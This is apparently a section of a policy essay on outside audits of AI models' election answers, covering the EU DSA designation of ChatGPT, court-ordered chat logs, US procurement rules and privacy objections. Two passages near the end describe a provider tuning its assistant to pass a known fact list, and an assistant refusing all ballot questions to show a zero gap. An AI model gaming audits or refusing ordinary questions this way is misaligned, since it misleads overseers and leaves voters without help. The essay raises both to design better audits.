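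In a related case, the research group AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries harm media pluralism by taking readers away from news sites, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*.

None of these new duties applies yet. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, gave the end of November as the deadline, but the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives January 2027, four months after the designation. Audits will take longer. The first companies were designated under the law in April 2023 and published their first audit reports about 19 months later. On the same schedule, ChatGPT's would appear in spring 2028.

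The law also wouldn't help with a ballot measure in an American city, because it covers risks in the EU. A researcher could use it to study a similar vote in a German town, and might learn something about how ChatGPT treats local votes in general.

### Whether the law covers conversations

The EU's designation of ChatGPT as a search engine has caused a dispute about which answers the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, cites a Politico report that it excludes most conversations. On this reading, the law covers a request for the names of the candidates in a local election but may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for.

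Vermeulen and Lemoine read the law more broadly. They argue that the designation doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and that the law requires a company to assess "related systems", which could include the chat function. They also argue that the duty to assess how the service selects, ranks and cites sources extends to much of the underlying model. The European Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and says that it can investigate related systems "where applicable", which leaves open whether the chat function is covered.

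Before the designation, the legal scholar Joan Barata objected that only some of ChatGPT's features are really search. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, Barata argued for separating tools that help people search from those that write elaborate answers, even when the answers start from a search. MLex reports that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers also asked the Commission whether search and conversation are one service or two, and whether treating them separately would leave gaps.

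Even on the narrow reading, a law limited to search would cover most first answers in an omission audit if ChatGPT searches the web for questions about European votes as often as Claude did in Anthropic's midterm tests. It should also cover the stages where a fact is left out because the search didn't return it or the assistant couldn't open the page it was on.

It is less clear what happens when ChatGPT reads the forecast and then leaves it out, or when the user asks a follow-up such as "so which way should I vote?", which ChatGPT might answer without another search. Memory may be the most serious gap. An auditor who wants to know whether supporters and opponents get different facts has to study what ChatGPT remembers about them, and OpenAI could argue that memory belongs to the chat function.

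### Courts and government buyers

An American court has forced a company to hand over far more text than any of these programs offers. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. In November 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations from 2022 to 2024, with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost all of them had nothing to do with the case, and offered to search for the relevant ones instead. The magistrate judge refused to change the order, and a district judge upheld it in January 2026.

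If one in 20,000 conversations concerned data center measures across the country, a fresh random sample of that size would contain about 1,000 of them. That would be enough to detect a 10-point gap, provided the auditor knew which side each voter was on. But the plaintiffs can use the logs only for the lawsuit, under a court order that keeps them confidential, and the newest conversations are two years old. The case shows that a company can remove names from millions of conversations and hand them over. It is a bad model for research, because the users had no say and lawyers for OpenAI's opponents received the actual text. A count of answers that mention a particular fact would expose much less.

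The US government can also set conditions as a customer. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The neutrality principle bars models that favor "ideological dogmas", and the order's main example of these is diversity, equity and inclusion. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to write both principles into contracts.

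Under the order, companies can show their neutrality by disclosing a model's instructions, specifications or test results, and agencies should avoid demanding more sensitive technical data where they can. Those documents could help an auditor, but they go to the agency that buys the model. The rules don't require anyone to measure which facts an answer leaves out. They also don't cover the version of an assistant that a voter uses at home or give outside researchers a right of access.

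### The objections to access

Privacy is the most obvious objection to giving outsiders access. People tell assistants about debts, illnesses and family quarrels, and users who asked about a ballot measure didn't agree to take part in a study. These are good reasons not to hand over raw conversations, even with the names removed, but they carry less weight against totals with added noise and count for little against retrieval traces or a dated list of changes. The secure room is the hardest to justify because auditors read conversations there. They can limit how much they read by using the room only to check the grader, and a provider that already lets its own staff read some conversations to investigate misuse can't argue that no person may ever do so.

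Companies also have secrets worth protecting. A full description of how an assistant chooses sources would help competitors, as well as campaigns that want their leaflets to appear in its answers. Auditors mostly don't need that description to measure omissions, and an inclusion rate reveals little about how the system works. Where a secret does matter, METR's arrangement is a reasonable compromise if the company redacts little, but if it redacts most of the evidence, outsiders again have to trust the company.

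The auditor also needs some secrecy. A provider that saw the ten facts in advance could make its assistant mention all of them and change nothing else. The auditor can publish a digital fingerprint of the reference list before the count and the list itself afterward, which proves that nobody changed it. If the count takes place inside the company, the provider eventually has to see the questions, but by then its assistant has already given the answers.

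Cost is a weaker objection than it first appears. Anthropic found its pilot slow and resource-intensive. Yet the computing for a large audit might be cheap. Suppose a conversation averages 2,000 tokens (words or word fragments) and a small model can read a million tokens for 10 cents. Screening 15.4 million conversations would then cost

15.4 million × 2,000 / 1 million × $0.10 = $3,080

Even at ten times that price, it would be a minor expense for a large AI company. Staff time is more expensive, particularly the legal review and the manual check of every description. Fixed questions would take less staff time because they produce no descriptions to check. A company could also approve one set and reuse it for hundreds of ballot measures, changing only the reference list. Small providers might still struggle, which is one argument for limiting legal duties to services above a certain size,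 as the EU does.

The most serious objection is that officials could use audits to pressure companies over their assistants' answers. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after some chatbots, asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism, put Trump last. A handful of answers to one loaded question is very weak evidence of bias, but a letter from a prosecutor can still make a company cautious. The federal purchasing rules raise a similar concern, because the government both defines neutrality and is a major customer.

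A company under such pressure may have its assistant stop answering. An assistant that refuses every question about the ballot measure mentions the forecast to 0% of supporters and 0% of opponents, so its inclusion gap is zero. Reporting only gaps would make this look like good performance, so an audit should also publish refusals and inclusion rates. Readers could then see when an assistant treats both sides equally only because it doesn't help either.

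The law can also separate the people who measure from the people who punish. It could give researchers with different politics the right to run counts using their own reference lists, and give officials no say over the contents. The DSA only partly does this. Researchers choose their own questions, but a regulator decides who gets the data, and the Commission can fine the company for failing to deal with the risks the researchers find.

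A government can also press a company in private, so refusing access wouldn't keep politics out of the answers. If officials persuaded a provider to stop mentioning the electricity forecast, no voter would notice. But if outside researchers were publishing the inclusion rate every week, the public would see the rate drop from 54% to nearly zero, and the provider would have to explain why.
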